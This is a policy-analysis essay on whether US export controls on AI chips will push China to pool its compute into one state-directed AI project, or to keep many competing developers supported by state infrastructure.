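# Whether Chip Shortages Push China Toward a Single National AI Project

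## The question, the chips and what a national project would be

Since October 2022 the United States has limited China's access to the most advanced chips for artificial intelligence (AI) and to the machines that make them. Analysts disagree about how the resulting shortage affects the way China organizes its AI development. Some expect it to push Beijing to gather scarce computing power into a single state-directed effort to build the most capable systems. Others expect China to keep its competing companies separate and help them with electricity, buildings and networks. The disagreement matters for the chip rules because a policy meant to slow China might also lead it to combine its many smaller AI efforts into one large one. It also matters because the United States and China together account for about 90 percent of the computing power behind leading AI systems, according to Woodward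 and Rogoyski (2026) in *Sovereign by necessity?*.

### Compute, clusters and the two kinds of work

Compute is the processing power that developers use to train and run AI models. A developer's compute depends on the number and speed of its chips. Most compute comes from AI accelerators, or AI chips, which do the arithmetic of AI models, mainly multiplying large tables of numbers, by carrying out many operations at once. The American company Nvidia designs the best-known ones, including the H100 and the later H200, and China's Huawei designs the Ascend series. Because a country's stock contains many different chips, analysts often convert it into H100-equivalents, the number of H100s that would have the same total speed.

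Developers use this compute in two ways. The first, training, builds a model and requires far more coordination between chips than the second. The developer divides the job among thousands of accelerators. Each one takes a share of the data or a part of the model, calculates how the model's internal numbers should change, and exchanges results with the others before the next step begins. This goes on for weeks or months, and a slow connection delays every chip that depends on it. Training therefore needs a cluster, a large group of accelerators joined by very fast links. *Where the Chips Fall*, a guide to the export rules from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington, compares a training cluster to thousands of factory floors that must constantly coordinate their work. It adds that even a fast chip sits idle unless its memory delivers data quickly enough.

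Inference means running the finished model for users. One chip or a small linked group can answer a request, and groups serving different users don't need to exchange data. A company can therefore spread inference over many buildings and cities, with a little delay for distant users. A thousand accelerators in each of a hundred towns can serve a great many people, but training a leading model on them would be much harder than on a hundred thousand in one place. Treating a country's total chip count as one training machine ignores that difficulty.

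The largest training runs used two chips in 2012 and hundreds of thousands in 2025, according to *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025), a commentary from the American research organization RAND. Developers can partly make up for weaker chips by using more of them. RAND estimated that matching 100,000 of Nvidia's B200s might take 300,000 of Huawei's Ascend 910Cs, and that the larger cluster would cost more to power and be harder to engineer.

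### The chip controls since 2022

On 7 October 2022 the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security began to require licenses for selling China advanced AI chips and the equipment to make them. Its *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022) gave China's military modernization and human rights abuses as the reasons. Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, versions of its controlled chips with slower links between them. The bureau restricted those chips too in October 2023, Nvidia brought out the weaker H20, and in December 2024 the bureau added high-bandwidth memory, the stacked memory that feeds an AI chip, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025). In April 2025 the Trump administration told Nvidia that the H20 also needed a license, according to Caixin's *Export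 Restriction Timeline* (2025). By August the administration had approved H20 sales in return for 15 percent of the proceeds, and in December 2025 President Trump offered China the much stronger H200 for a 25 percent fee. A rule of 15 January 2026 then moved such chips from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Legal Authority for Export Controls and Tariffs on Semiconductor Chips* (2026). Under one condition, described in Mayer Brown's *Administration Policies on Advanced AI Chips Codified, with Reverberations Across AI Ecosystem* (2026), a seller must send China and Macau less than half the processing power it ships to American customers. On 17 November 2026 Nvidia's interim chief executive said that the company no longer shipped licensed chips of the H200's generation to China and had no current plans to resume, according to AsiaOne's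 *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). A further rule took effect two days later. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that sellers anywhere in the world now need a license if they know that their chips will go to a data center that provides companies headquartered in China with more compute than roughly 750 H200s. The same rule requires licenses for AI chips bound for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with exceptions for American companies there, and formally repeals most of a worldwide licensing scheme from January 2025 that the Trump administration had declined to enforce.

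### The Chinese actors

The National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC) is China's economic planning agency and steers large infrastructure programs. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) regulates the telecom and electronics industries. The National Data Administration, which Beijing set up in 2023 under the NDRC, coordinates policy on data and on the infrastructure that stores and moves it. Three state-owned telecom companies, China Mobile, China Telecom and China Unicom, run the networks and many of the data centers. Huawei, a private company that Washington has blacklisted since 2019, supplies the main domestic alternative to Nvidia. The leading developers, which train models near the best in the country, include Alibaba, Tencent, TikTok's owner ByteDance, and the younger firms DeepSeek and Moonshot. They are private companies that compete with one another.

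### Five degrees of centralization

The claim that China is "centralizing compute" can mean quite different things. We can distinguish five degrees of centralization, ordered by how much control passes from the developers to the state.

1. The state plans where data centers go. East Data West Computing, which the NDRC launched in 2022, steers construction toward eight regional hubs, as *Navigating the AI-Energy Nexus with Geopolitical Insight* (2025) describes. Whoever owns the chips still decides what to do with them.
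2. The state runs a shared register and market for spare capacity. China's national computing network, a program to register, connect and schedule computing capacity across the country, is the main example. An owner with idle chips can rent them to a user in another province.
3. The state allocates scarce chips among firms. Beijing came close to this in 2026, when it licensed imports of the H200 case by case and approved the first deliveries for ByteDance and Tencent, as reported by James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*. The firms direct the chips once they have them.
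4. The state builds clusters for a few chosen developers. Suppose a ministry paid for 100,000 linked Ascend chips and let three companies take turns on them. Each company would still train its own model, but it would depend on the ministry for the means.
5. One state-directed project holds most of the country's advanced compute. The usual comparison is the Manhattan Project, the American wartime program that built the atomic bomb.

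Most writing on what a national AI project would be concerns the United States. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) treats such a project as the extreme end of state involvement, in which the government brings all work on artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people across most mental tasks, under its direct control in one project. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) compares a national project to the Manhattan Project and the Apollo moon program. It also allows for softer versions, and its early steps include public money for computing infrastructure and help with companies' security.

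The analogies fit China imperfectly. There was no private atomic bomb industry in 1942, but China already has several capable AI developers with their own chips, staff and customers. A national project would have to absorb them, deprive them of resources or outgrow them. This is why the word "most" in the definition matters. A state laboratory would only be a sixth competitor if it had a fifth of the country's advanced compute and five companies shared the rest.

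A government can skip some of these degrees, and reaching one does not mean it will reach the next. It can build clusters for favored developers without running a market in spare capacity, and planning where data centers go does not by itself lead to a single project. Allocation can even work against concentration, because a ministry that divides a shipment of chips among ten companies may keep some in business that would otherwise have been outbid. Planning or a shared market is therefore weak evidence that a single national project is coming.

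### From denied chips to a single competitor

The claim that the controls lead to such a project has four steps. The United States denies China chips, compute becomes scarce, Beijing responds by pooling the available compute, and the pool produces one concentrated competitor. Any one of these steps could fail even if the others held.

Export controls create a shortage only if they keep out chips that Chinese developers would otherwise have bought and the developers cannot get the same computing power elsewhere. They might get it by smuggling chips, using larger numbers of weaker chips, buying Chinese-made chips or renting Nvidia chips in foreign data centers. The last route prompted a US rule in November 2026. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) explains that the rule responds to the use of data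 centers in third countries to get around existing restrictions.

A chip shortage favors pooling only if it is a certain size. RAND compares compute to factory equipment. A manufacturer with fewer production lines can still make a flagship product, but not many different products or large volumes. By the same reasoning, a country short of chips can still train a competitive model, but fewer of its companies can stay at the frontier, and they can't offer their services as widely. RAND does not predict that Beijing will pool compute, though one would expect the number of frontier companies to fall before it did.

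Some invented numbers show how narrow the range is. Say that a leading model needs a cluster of 100,000 H100-equivalents and that five developers have 60,000 each to spare for training. None of them can train such a model alone, but together they can. Had they 150,000 each, they would have no need to pool. Had they 15,000 each, the combined 75,000 would still fall short. In general, if *k* developers share a total *T* equally and a leading training run needs *N*, pooling decides whether the country can train a leading model only when

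*T*/*k* < *N* ≤ *T*.

Even then, the shortage does not require a single project. The five developers in the example have 300,000 chips between them, enough for three leading clusters. Scarcity alone forces a single project only when *T* is less than twice *N*. Outside that range, a government might still choose one project to make a single training run as large as possible, but the shortage would not require it. The range also changes, since *N* has grown fast and *T* grows with every chip that China makes or imports. *T* counts only the chips left after inference and everyday research.

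The next step, pooling, requires a government that wants a single project and can bring it about. Beijing could instead respond to a shortage by letting companies bid against each other, paying for more domestic chip production, or rationing chips. To pool at the fifth degree, it would have to take working chips from companies that earn money with them, or claim most of the new supply for years. The chips would also have to work together. Putting mixed accelerators in fifty cities under one authority would change who controls them but would not create a training cluster.

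Besides chips, training models takes engineers, data and a lot of know-how, most of which is in the companies. A pool of chips becomes the one Chinese competitor only if the people move with the hardware and the developers left outside can no longer keep up.

Each step depends on those before it, so the conclusion is less likely to hold than any single step. Someone who gave each of the four steps a 70 percent chance, assuming the earlier ones held, should give all four together about 24 percent. A person can therefore find every step plausible and still have good reason to doubt the conclusion. The 24 percent figure illustrates the arithmetic and is not a forecast.

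### What would have happened anyway

The effect of the chip controls is the difference between what Beijing does and what it would have done without them. If China does centralize, the part that would have happened anyway should not be credited to the controls.

Beijing launched East Data West Computing in February 2022, eight months before the first of the October rules, so the controls cannot have caused the decision to start it. They may have led Beijing to enlarge or redirect it later. The period before October 2022 is not a clean baseline either, because officials in Beijing had reason to expect trouble over chips well before then. The Congressional Research Service dates the American effort to tighten controls on advanced semiconductors to 2018 and China's policy of building a complete domestic chip industry to 2014.

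The United States has more AI chips than any other country, and nobody is denying it any. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* notes that in 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China still called for a program like the Manhattan Project to reach AGI first. Rivalry and fear of falling behind can evidently make people want a national project even without a chip shortage. If Beijing came to want one, its motives might be the same, and the shortage would then have affected the project's timing or form more than its existence.

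Beijing's responses to changes in the controls would be better evidence. If scarcity drives pooling, pooling should speed up after a tightening, such as the H20 restriction of April 2025, and slow down after a loosening, such as the H200 rule of January 2026. Pooling driven by other causes, such as a long-standing preference for state planning, would not follow this pattern. The 2026 loosening is an imperfect test, however, because Beijing itself restricted H200 imports to reduce its dependence on American technology. Some of that year's shortage was therefore China's own choice, and any pooling that resulted from that part would not be an effect of the American rules.

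## The case that a chip shortage leads to one concentrated effort

Barath Harithas, a former senior fellow at CSIS, argues that Beijing will respond to a chip shortage by pooling chips. In CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel*, he says the chip controls should be judged by whether China can gather enough chips for at least one laboratory to keep up, rather than by national totals. He projected that at the end of 2025 the United States would have about 14.3 million AI accelerators and China about 4.6 million. But a single laboratory trains a leading model, and the largest American training runs at the time, at xAI's Memphis site, used about 100,000 chips. He draws a comparison with nuclear deterrence, which does not require a country to have as many warheads as its rival.

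A hundred thousand chips are about 2 percent of 4.6 million, and the share would stay below 7 percent even at the three-to-one ratio that RAND estimated for Huawei's chips. The strategy therefore looks feasible, but the case for a single project is weaker, because China could build one such cluster and leave the rest of its chips where they are. Scarcity strengthens the case only as the number of chips needed for a cluster grows. Harithas expects it to grow, with American clusters reaching 300,000 to 500,000 chips and later a million.

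### What a planner short of chips would do

Harithas reasons from first principles about what a Chinese planner would do. The planner would begin by streamlining the bureaucracy. In 2018 China's science ministry absorbed work from 15 other state bodies and, by his account, was overwhelmed. In 2023 Beijing moved much of that work elsewhere and made the smaller ministry the office of a new party commission. Harithas sees this as preparation for a long technological contest. But he also describes the 2018 expansion as too much centralization, which could make a planner wary of centralizing again.

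The planner would then build clusters of 100,000 chips or more, so that at least one Chinese laboratory could nearly match the American ones. Harithas cites the national computing network as evidence that Beijing is already centralizing compute. But that network is mainly a market for spare capacity, whereas he predicts state-built clusters or a single project.

He also expects China to conceal the effort. It might put clusters inside aluminum smelters or in industrial parks near the Three Gorges Dam, where their power use would not stand out, and Washington might learn of a major advance only one or two years later. He suggests that the network's modest public target may itself be meant to mislead. This makes the prediction hard to test, since outsiders cannot tell whether a cluster is hidden or does not exist. Beijing has been open about the general ambition, however, and the government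 work report of March 2026 called for "ultra-large" computing clusters, according to Global Neighbours' *China's AI boom is rewiring its power grid*.

Finally, the planner would look for ways around the shortage, such as unconventional chips and algorithms that need less compute. Harithas mentions reports that China already trains models across several data centers. If any of these methods succeeded, China would have less need to put many chips in one place, so this part of the plan works against the plan to pool chips.

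Harithas argues that if the trend continues, a single leading model will need millions of chips by 2030, and the strategy of assembling a cluster from smuggled, modified and domestic chips will no longer be enough. In his view, the controls cannot keep China out today, but they can help raise the entry requirement until such clusters fail. China's own production might not make up the shortfall soon. *Geopolitics of AI*, from the American research group Epoch AI, estimates that Huawei will make less than 4 percent as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026.

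### China in the scenario *AI 2027*

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) presents a similar idea as a story with specific dates. Daniel Kokotajlo is a former OpenAI researcher, and his group, the AI Futures Project, published the story in April 2025 as its best guess about the future. The group drew on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people. In the story, the invented companies DeepCent and OpenBrain represent the leading AI developers in China and America.

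In the scenario, China has about 12 percent of the world's AI compute in mid-2026, or 3 million H100-equivalents, and DeepCent is about six months behind OpenBrain. China's leader has long distrusted software companies, but party hawks persuade him that he can no longer ignore the race to AGI, and he begins to nationalize AI research. At first the companies share only ideas. By the end of the year they also share finished models and divide tasks, so that one data center trains a new model while another runs experiments. Over about a year, the best researchers join a collective under DeepCent. Most new chips go to the Centralized Development Zone, a new site beside the Tianwan nuclear power plant.

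| Date in the scenario | Chinese compute working for the national effort | Chinese compute at the Tianwan site |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-2026 | Almost 50% | Share not given; over 80% of new chips go there |
| February 2027 | Not given | 40% |
| August 2027 | Almost all | More than half |
| December 2027 | Not given | About 70% |

Kokotajlo and colleagues say the early figures are not higher because much of China's compute runs services such as social media recommendations or sits in small clusters around the country. Companies have also placed large chip orders that they don't want to hand over. In the scenario, the site has 2 million H100-equivalents and draws 2 gigawatts by February 2027, yet OpenBrain still has twice DeepCent's compute. A shorter summary by the AI Futures Project gives the site 10 percent of the world's compute in 2026. The full scenario implies about half that even in February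 2027, since 40 percent of 12 percent is roughly 5 percent.

In the scenario, the benefit of pooling chips depends partly on a successful theft. DeepCent has to link chips of different makes, many of which cannot use Nvidia's software, and its training code is slower and fails more often. Chinese spies steal an American model in February 2027, and DeepCent largely solves these problems by using it for the engineering. Within a month or so, its clusters run almost as efficiently as the American ones.

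*Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025), a supplement to the scenario, projects that China's share of world compute will stay at about 13 percent through 2027, while the portion China uses to develop AGI will rise from 2 percent of the world total to 12 percent. Most of that gain comes from moving chips out of other work. Merging companies would not by itself produce it, because the initial 2 percent already covers all Chinese AGI development. Dean also expects Google to raise the AGI share of its AI compute from about 30 percent to 90 percent without a government order. A state can speed up such a shift, but a company that sees enough profit in it will make it anyway.

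Merging also matters because progress depends on how much compute a single project has, according to *Why America Wins*, a companion essay from AI Futures Project. The essay estimates that DeepSeek has barely 1 percent of the world's advanced compute. If China pooled its compute, one project could have 10 percent, compared with 15 to 20 percent for the leading American project. China could then stay three to six months behind despite having a fifth as much compute as the United States. The essay lists rapid, near-complete Chinese centralization among its conservative assumptions, meaning ones that favor China. It therefore assumes fast pooling partly to test its claim that America stays ahead.

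### How the scenario's 2026 compares with events

The scenario was close to right about China's share of world compute. EU 2031's *Compute Forecast*, part of a later scenario about Europe, cites an Epoch AI estimate of 11.5 percent. That estimate measures chips by the electricity they use, which overstates China's share because its chips tend to do less work per watt.

The nationalization did not happen on the scenario's schedule. By December 2026, no merger of China's leading developers was publicly known, nor was any site taking 80 percent of the country's new chips. In October, Epoch AI still counted six leading Chinese AI firms, each earning its own revenue from apps, model access and other services. DeepSeek, one of the companies behind the fictional DeepCent, was preparing to sell shares on Shanghai's STAR Market in 2027, according to the news site Forkast. DeepSeek has state-backed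 investors, but a company about to join a national collective would be unlikely to prepare a stock listing. Beijing also gave its first H200 approvals to two rival companies rather than to one project.

Chinese suppliers compete too. At the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai in July 2026, nearly every major computing vendor showed its own "supernode", a system that links many accelerators so that they work like one machine. China Daily's *Supernodes emerging as new standard for computing power* (2026) names Huawei, Lenovo and Sugon among them. *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026) describes an industry working around its compute limits through hardware, open models and data. A planner could buy such systems for a national cluster, but their existence is not evidence that one is under way.

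The scenario may have been wrong only about timing. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), by two of the scenario's own writers, found that measurable progress in 2025 ran at about 65 percent of the predicted pace. The scenario placed the nationalization in mid-2026, about 15 months after publication. At the slower pace, those 15 months become about 23, which moves the nationalization to around March 2027. This adjustment makes sense only if the leader's decision follows AI progress, and it would not help if the scenario had misjudged Chinese politics.

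The year did provide a test of the political trigger. Anthropic, a leading American developer, withheld its Mythos model from general release because of the model's hacking ability. Reports in June said that the US National Security Agency was using it to look for weaknesses in Chinese networks. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* adds that Mythos was the main reason the May summit in Beijing was considering a US-China dialogue on governing such models. These events would have strongly supported the fictional hawks' case. There is no public sign that Beijing responded by starting to merge its developers, though it could have done so secretly. One such alarm may not be enough to prompt a merger, although the scenario's leader acted on weaker evidence of a threat.

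### Why scarcity might favor concentration

The argument rests on four claims: the minimum scale needed to build leading models is rising, developers waste resources duplicating each other's work, the state has the power to direct resources, and the reward for winning is growing. It does not depend on the scenario's dates.

The minimum scale needed to compete rises as training runs grow. *China's AI Chip Deficit*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, estimates that the compute used for a leading run has grown 4.2 times a year since 2018. Dean expects the world's stock of AI compute to grow 2.25 times a year, with China's share roughly constant. Suppose that a leading run needs a tenth of China's training compute today, so that ten equal developers could each carry one out. If both trends continued, a run would need 19 percent of that compute after one year, leaving room for five leading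 developers. It would need 35 percent after two years, leaving room for two, and 65 percent after three, leaving room for one. After four years, a leading run would need more than all of China's training compute.

The starting tenth is invented, but the growth rates determine how long the country would have enough compute for exactly one project. At these rates, that stage lasts about 13 months. The stock might grow faster. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that the world's stock tripled in 2025, and at that rate the stage would last about two years. The calculation gives a rough timetable for Harithas's limit, since the pressure to form a single project would be strongest shortly before even a single project became too small.

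The minimum may no longer be rising so fast. When the AI Futures Project graded its predictions in February 2026, it guessed that no leading company had done a training run much larger than the one for OpenAI's GPT-4.5, released a year earlier, though it was very unsure. Developers were still adding compute, but they can also use it to run experiments, generate training data and serve customers. Dean expects experiments to take 35 percent of a leading company's compute by late 2027, up from 4 percent in 2024. A developer can run many experiments in separate buildings, so an organization with more compute would still learn faster but would have less need for one enormous cluster.

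A chip shortage strengthens the case for concentrating AI development because separate companies duplicate each other's training. Five companies that train nearly the same model use about five times the compute that one would. Dean estimates that OpenAI used about 40 percent of its compute on training runs in 2024. If five Chinese developers of equal size did the same, replacing their five training programs with one would free 32 percent of their combined compute. Alternatively, they could put five times as much compute into one model. They could not save much on serving customers, whose queries would still need answers. The savings also require someone to know in advance which training program to keep, and Harithas concedes that China might concentrate its bets in the wrong places. Having several companies try slightly different methods provides some protection if one method fails.

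Chinese officials have considerable influence over where chips and electricity go. State-backed data centers must use domestic chips, and subsidies cover up to half of their power bills, according to the consultancy Sinolytics. In May 2026, the NDRC, the energy regulator and two other bodies issued a plan to secure power for AI by 2027, according to Global Neighbours. With these tools, the government could supply a giant cluster faster than a company negotiating alone. So far, however, officials have not concentrated construction in one place, and Sinolytics counts more than 30 cities building AI centers.

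The case for concentration is stronger if the leading project could win a lasting advantage. In *AI 2027*, the best models do AI research themselves, so a project with more compute improves its models faster and uses them to improve the next ones. By August 2027 in the scenario, AI speeds up research by a factor of 25 in America and 10 in China. If leaders believed that a few months' delay would decide military power for decades, they would accept losses in consumer services that they would not accept today. Secrecy would also matter more, giving them a reason to gather researchers and chips in one place even without a shortage. The fictional Tianwan site cuts its outside connections, and American cyberattacks on it do little damage. However, one site is easier to bomb than fifty, and the scenario's Pentagon draws up plans to attack Chinese data centers.

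Beijing has a strong reason to insist on a single project only if it considers second place intolerable and lacks the chips for two serious attempts at first. If the stakes were lower, the minimum scale needed to compete would give it a reason to let weaker companies drop out of the race. High stakes would lead it to fund several competitors generously if there were no chip shortage.

### Who else makes the argument

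Few other writers predict that the chip shortage will lead to a single Chinese project. RAND comes close, saying that China can still give enough compute to individual high-priority projects. In *An "Optimistic" 2027 Timeline*, a story on an online forum, China pools its resources in an all-out attempt to overtake the United States after the destruction of TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most advanced chips. The story borrows the fictional companies OpenBrain and DeepCent from *AI 2027*, so it adds little independent support.

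Fewer still argue against the chip controls because they might create one large rival. The Cairo Review essay comes closest, warning that American attempts to deny China key components, if justified as safety measures, may lead both governments to pull their leading laboratories closer to the state. It attributes this risk more to mutual suspicion than to scarce compute, and it does not predict that Beijing will nationalize the laboratories.

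Critics of the controls usually object on other grounds. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argues that better algorithms, weak enforcement and a growing grey market let China get around them. Brookings' *If superintelligence isn't imminent, the Trump administration may be right to loosen* objects that strict controls may fail while shutting American suppliers out of the world's largest chip market. Heritage Foundation's *Supercharging China's AI Capabilities Would Be a Mistake*, which supports the controls, disputes opponents' claim that Chinese chips have already caught up.

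Most of those who expect concentration want the controls kept or tightened. Harithas wants them to raise the cost of competing. The AI Futures Project would prefer an international agreement to a race, but it tells readers who care about winning that nothing matters more than enforcing the chip rules, because China can pool only the chips that reach it. The Washington Examiner opinion piece *AI export controls are needed to stop Chinese dominance* likewise treats Xi Jinping's pursuit of AGI as a reason for broad controls. All three positions are consistent if Beijing would concentrate its compute with or without the American rules, but they are harder to defend if the rules cause the concentration.

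### A useful project and an ordered one

Harithas shows why a planner might want to pool chips, and *AI 2027* describes a fictional scenario in which a leader orders it. Neither work presents a Chinese plan to merge the leading developers, and the fact that a merger would be useful is not evidence of one. Governments leave many useful things undone because they would hurt people the government needs or because an easier measure is enough.

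In the scenario, a merger would be useful to Washington too. By August 2027 the White House has a contingency plan to give OpenBrain its competitors' data centers, which would raise the company's share of world compute from 20 percent to 50 percent. That gain is larger than any available to China. Yet earlier in the year the president declines to nationalize OpenBrain because his advisers warn that doing so would ruin a productive company. The Cairo Review raises the same worry about China, where a seized laboratory could lose its best researchers and slow down while it reports to officials. The scenario's outcome, a single project in China and competing companies in the United States, depends on Chinese leaders giving this risk less weight than American leaders do. They might, but the chip shortage does not establish that they would.

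The government could also ration chips or build a shared cluster instead of merging companies. Either would bring some of the benefits of scale without breaking up companies that serve hundreds of millions of people. These options become less adequate as training runs grow, but a merger would still require leaders in Beijing to decide that China must be at the frontier and that getting there is worth taking chips from ByteDance and Alibaba.

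Such a decision would be hard to hide completely, even if the buildings were disguised. Companies that had been buying chips would stop receiving them, well-known researchers would leave their employers for the same place, and DeepSeek would probably not go ahead with a stock listing that requires it to publish its accounts.

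## The case that China will keep many competing developers

Those who expect China to keep many AI developers agree that the state is deeply involved, but they think officials supply what every developer needs and leave companies to build the models. Yu (2026), in *China's Approach to AI*, calls this "managed pluralism" and cites the official slogan that the government builds the stage and enterprises put on the show.

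### The stage and the show

The lowest layer of Yu's stage is energy. Planners coordinate wind farms, nuclear stations and data centers, and China has about twice the energy capacity of the United States. The layers above it are computing hubs, domestic chips with a guaranteed minimum of state-linked demand, and engineers trained at universities with national funding. A power line to Inner Mongolia can serve rival companies' data centers, so the state can spend heavily on AI without choosing a winner.

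The state also sets the terms of the competition, for example by steering state-linked data centers toward domestic chips. A commentary on the New Zealand site interest.co.nz compares the Chinese government to a platform company such as Apple, which builds the system that other firms compete on and governs how they deal with one another. It adds that Beijing has at times stepped in to curb what it calls excessive competition. Managed pluralism describes how Beijing behaves now, but Beijing could also use its control to end the competition.

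Rui Ma, who founded the research firm Tech Buzz China, told Leong (2026) in *Mapping the China AI Ecosystem with Rui Ma* that the Chinese government is not trying to build a giant AI company. In her view, it wants the best technology to survive, spread widely, get cheaper and run on Chinese hardware. Several competing suppliers serve those aims at least as well as one.

### Provinces that compete with each other

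Much of the state's support reaches companies through provinces and cities, which compete with one another. *National Orchestration and Provincial Competition*, in American Affairs, describes how Beijing sets a direction and offers money on condition that provinces add their own. The National AI Industry Investment Fund, for instance, started with 60 billion yuan ($8.2 billion) and requires provincial matching funds. Local officials win promotion by delivering visible results in the sectors Beijing favors, so each has a reason to want an AI success in their own area.

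One result is a bidding war over compute vouchers, which the NDRC has encouraged since December 2023. A voucher typically covers 30 to 60 percent of what a company pays to rent computing time for training a model. Most are worth $140,000 to $200,000, but Hangzhou, home of DeepSeek and Alibaba, has offered up to $1.1 million. Vouchers help small developers get started, but they can't keep a developer at the frontier because they are tiny compared with the cost of a leading model.

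The officials' incentives matter more. According to Graylin and colleagues, Beijing judges regional leaders on jobs, business and tax revenue growth, innovation and social stability. A provincial leader who gave up a leading developer to a national project would probably do worse on all but the last. In *Forged in a Knife Fight*, Lin (2026) counts more than thirty provincial governments backing their own preferred firms, and notes that Anhui province, in its AI plan, gives regional competition as the reason for its investments. Officials as well as companies would therefore resist a merger, and Harithas's account of what a planner would do omits this resistance within the state.

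Provincial rivalry also scatters chips. American Affairs estimates that Guizhou, a poor province that has specialized in data centers, has AI capacity equivalent to about 47,000 H100s across more than fifty sites. That averages fewer than 1,000 per site, and the province's total is about a quarter of xAI's capacity at its Memphis site. In July 2025 Xi Jinping complained about such duplication, asking whether every province had to develop AI, computing power and electric vehicles.

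### Getting more from the same chips

Xi's complaint could be a first step toward concentration. Kendra Schaefer, a partner at the consultancy Trivium China, sees a different response to the chip controls in the 15th Five-Year Plan, which Beijing issued in March 2026 to guide policy through 2030. In DigiChina's specialist forum *Technology in China's 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026), she agrees that the controls are pushing Beijing toward central action, but argues that the action is meant to make better use of the chips China already has.

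She says Beijing is pursuing this in three ways. It is extending the national computing network that sends work to underused data centers. It is restraining local officials who built data centers without checking whether there was enough power or demand. It also wants companies and public bodies to move to the public cloud, where they would rent computing from large providers such as Alibaba Cloud and Huawei Cloud.

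Schaefer cites figures from CAICT, a state-backed think tank, to show how far the last change has to go. They put the cloud utilization rate at about 28 percent in China and 60 percent in the United States. The rate reflects how much organizations rely on cloud services instead of their own machines, not how busy China's AI chips are, so it does not show that 72 percent of them are idle.

Chinese state companies and agencies have long bought their own servers, and their small data centers compete with the large cloud providers for AI chips. Suppose ten agencies each need 100 chips at their busiest hour but only 30 on average. With separate data centers, they must buy 1,000 chips. If their busy hours differ, a cloud provider might serve all ten with 400. The other 600 would be available to other users without any developer losing its independence.

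Schaefer expects this kind of intervention because, she argues, the state can do little more to speed up advanced chipmaking, which is now an engineering problem, but can directly reduce waste in data centers. She adds that China would benefit from reducing this waste whatever happens to the controls. In terms of the five degrees of centralization, most of this is planning and a shared market for capacity. The move to the cloud concentrates chips in several competing companies, though it would leave Beijing with fewer owners to deal with if it later wanted to take control of the country's compute.

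Other contributors to the forum find support for companies in the Plan. Ben Murphy of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology points out that the Plan promises leading companies more freedom to choose technical methods, partners and spending in state-funded projects. Paul Triolo of the Asia Society notes that Beijing wants to lower compute costs for small and medium-sized firms, but also to explore building "ultra-large" computing clusters. These clusters could serve a few chosen developers, which would be the fourth degree of centralization, or be open to any company that pays.

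Charles Sun, a fellow at the Yale School of Management, explains in the same forum that the state seldom needs to give orders because subsidies and government purchasing make it cheapest for companies to do what Beijing wants. The finance ministry has proposed a 20 percent discount for domestic products when agencies compare bids. A Chinese system priced at 100 million yuan would then count as 80 million and beat a foreign one priced at 85 million. The developer Zhipu adapted its models to Huawei and Cambricon chips before the Plan was final because public contracts had in effect come to require it. Cheng (2025) found the same pattern in local government, where officials rely more on financial support than on commands to align AI firms with national goals.

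A government that can get companies to cooperate by offering a discount has less reason to take them over. But these incentives influence decisions where the options cost about the same, such as which chip to support. Persuading ByteDance to hand over its training clusters would take far more. Sun's argument explains why Beijing has managed without orders so far, but Beijing has not yet asked for anything that large.

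### How much competition there was in 2026

The number of competitors depends on what one counts. Lin cites 5,100 Chinese AI firms, most of which presumably use models rather than train leading ones. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, says dozens of companies build competitive models. Gul's list includes DeepSeek, Moonshot, Zhipu (now Z.ai), Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent, Baidu, Huawei, iFlytek, SenseTime, StepFun, Baichuan and MiniMax. Epoch AI applies a stricter standard and counts six leading firms.

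New companies were still entering in 2026. Xiaomi, which makes phones and cars, released its first MiMo models in 2025, and Meituan, a food delivery company, released LongCat 2.0 in June 2026. Gul reports that Meituan trained it entirely on Chinese chips. In October, The Information's *China's AI Model Race Is Just Getting More Crowded* described Xiaomi, Meituan and the game maker miHoYo as big companies joining the race from other parts of the technology industry. All three had other businesses to fund their models, which start-ups usually lack.

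These companies compete hard on price. Developers charge by the token, a word or piece of a word that a model reads or writes. In April 2026 DeepSeek launched V4 Pro at $3.48 per million output tokens, when OpenAI charged $30 for GPT-5.5, according to The Wire China. A month later DeepSeek made a 75 percent discount permanent, lowering the price to $0.87, according to The Next Web's *DeepSeek made its 75% discount permanent. The AI price war just escalated*. Xiaomi then cut the price of MiMo-V2.5 by as much as 99 percent. Within a week, the model's use rose more than tenfold and it became the sixth most used on OpenRouter, an American marketplace for many companies' models, according to Chang in *DeepSeek V4 forces rivals to slash prices, rattling China's cloud providers*.

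By late July MiMo-V2.5 ranked first on OpenRouter with 9.77 trillion tokens, ahead of models from DeepSeek and Tencent, according to *Big AI keeps making the same mistake about Chinese AI companies* (2026). But OpenRouter is a small part of the market. People's Daily Online's *China's homegrown large models power the global open-source ecosystem* (2026) puts the use of Chinese models there at 119 trillion tokens in one November week, while China alone uses more than 500 trillion tokens a day. OpenRouter's customers can also switch models easily, so the ranking is good evidence that they respond to prices but weak evidence that the leader has the most capable model.

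Developers also competed on capability. In July, Moonshot's Kimi K3 ranked third in the world on tests by the independent firm Artificial Analysis, behind models from Anthropic and OpenAI, according to Xinhua's *China reshapes global AI landscape with trillion-parameter open-weight models* (2026). Alibaba promptly previewed a rival model nearly as large. A month earlier, Chang's *Zhipu, DeepSeek push China's trillion-parameter AI frontier amid US clampdown* (2026) described several developers building models of this size while still competing aggressively on price.

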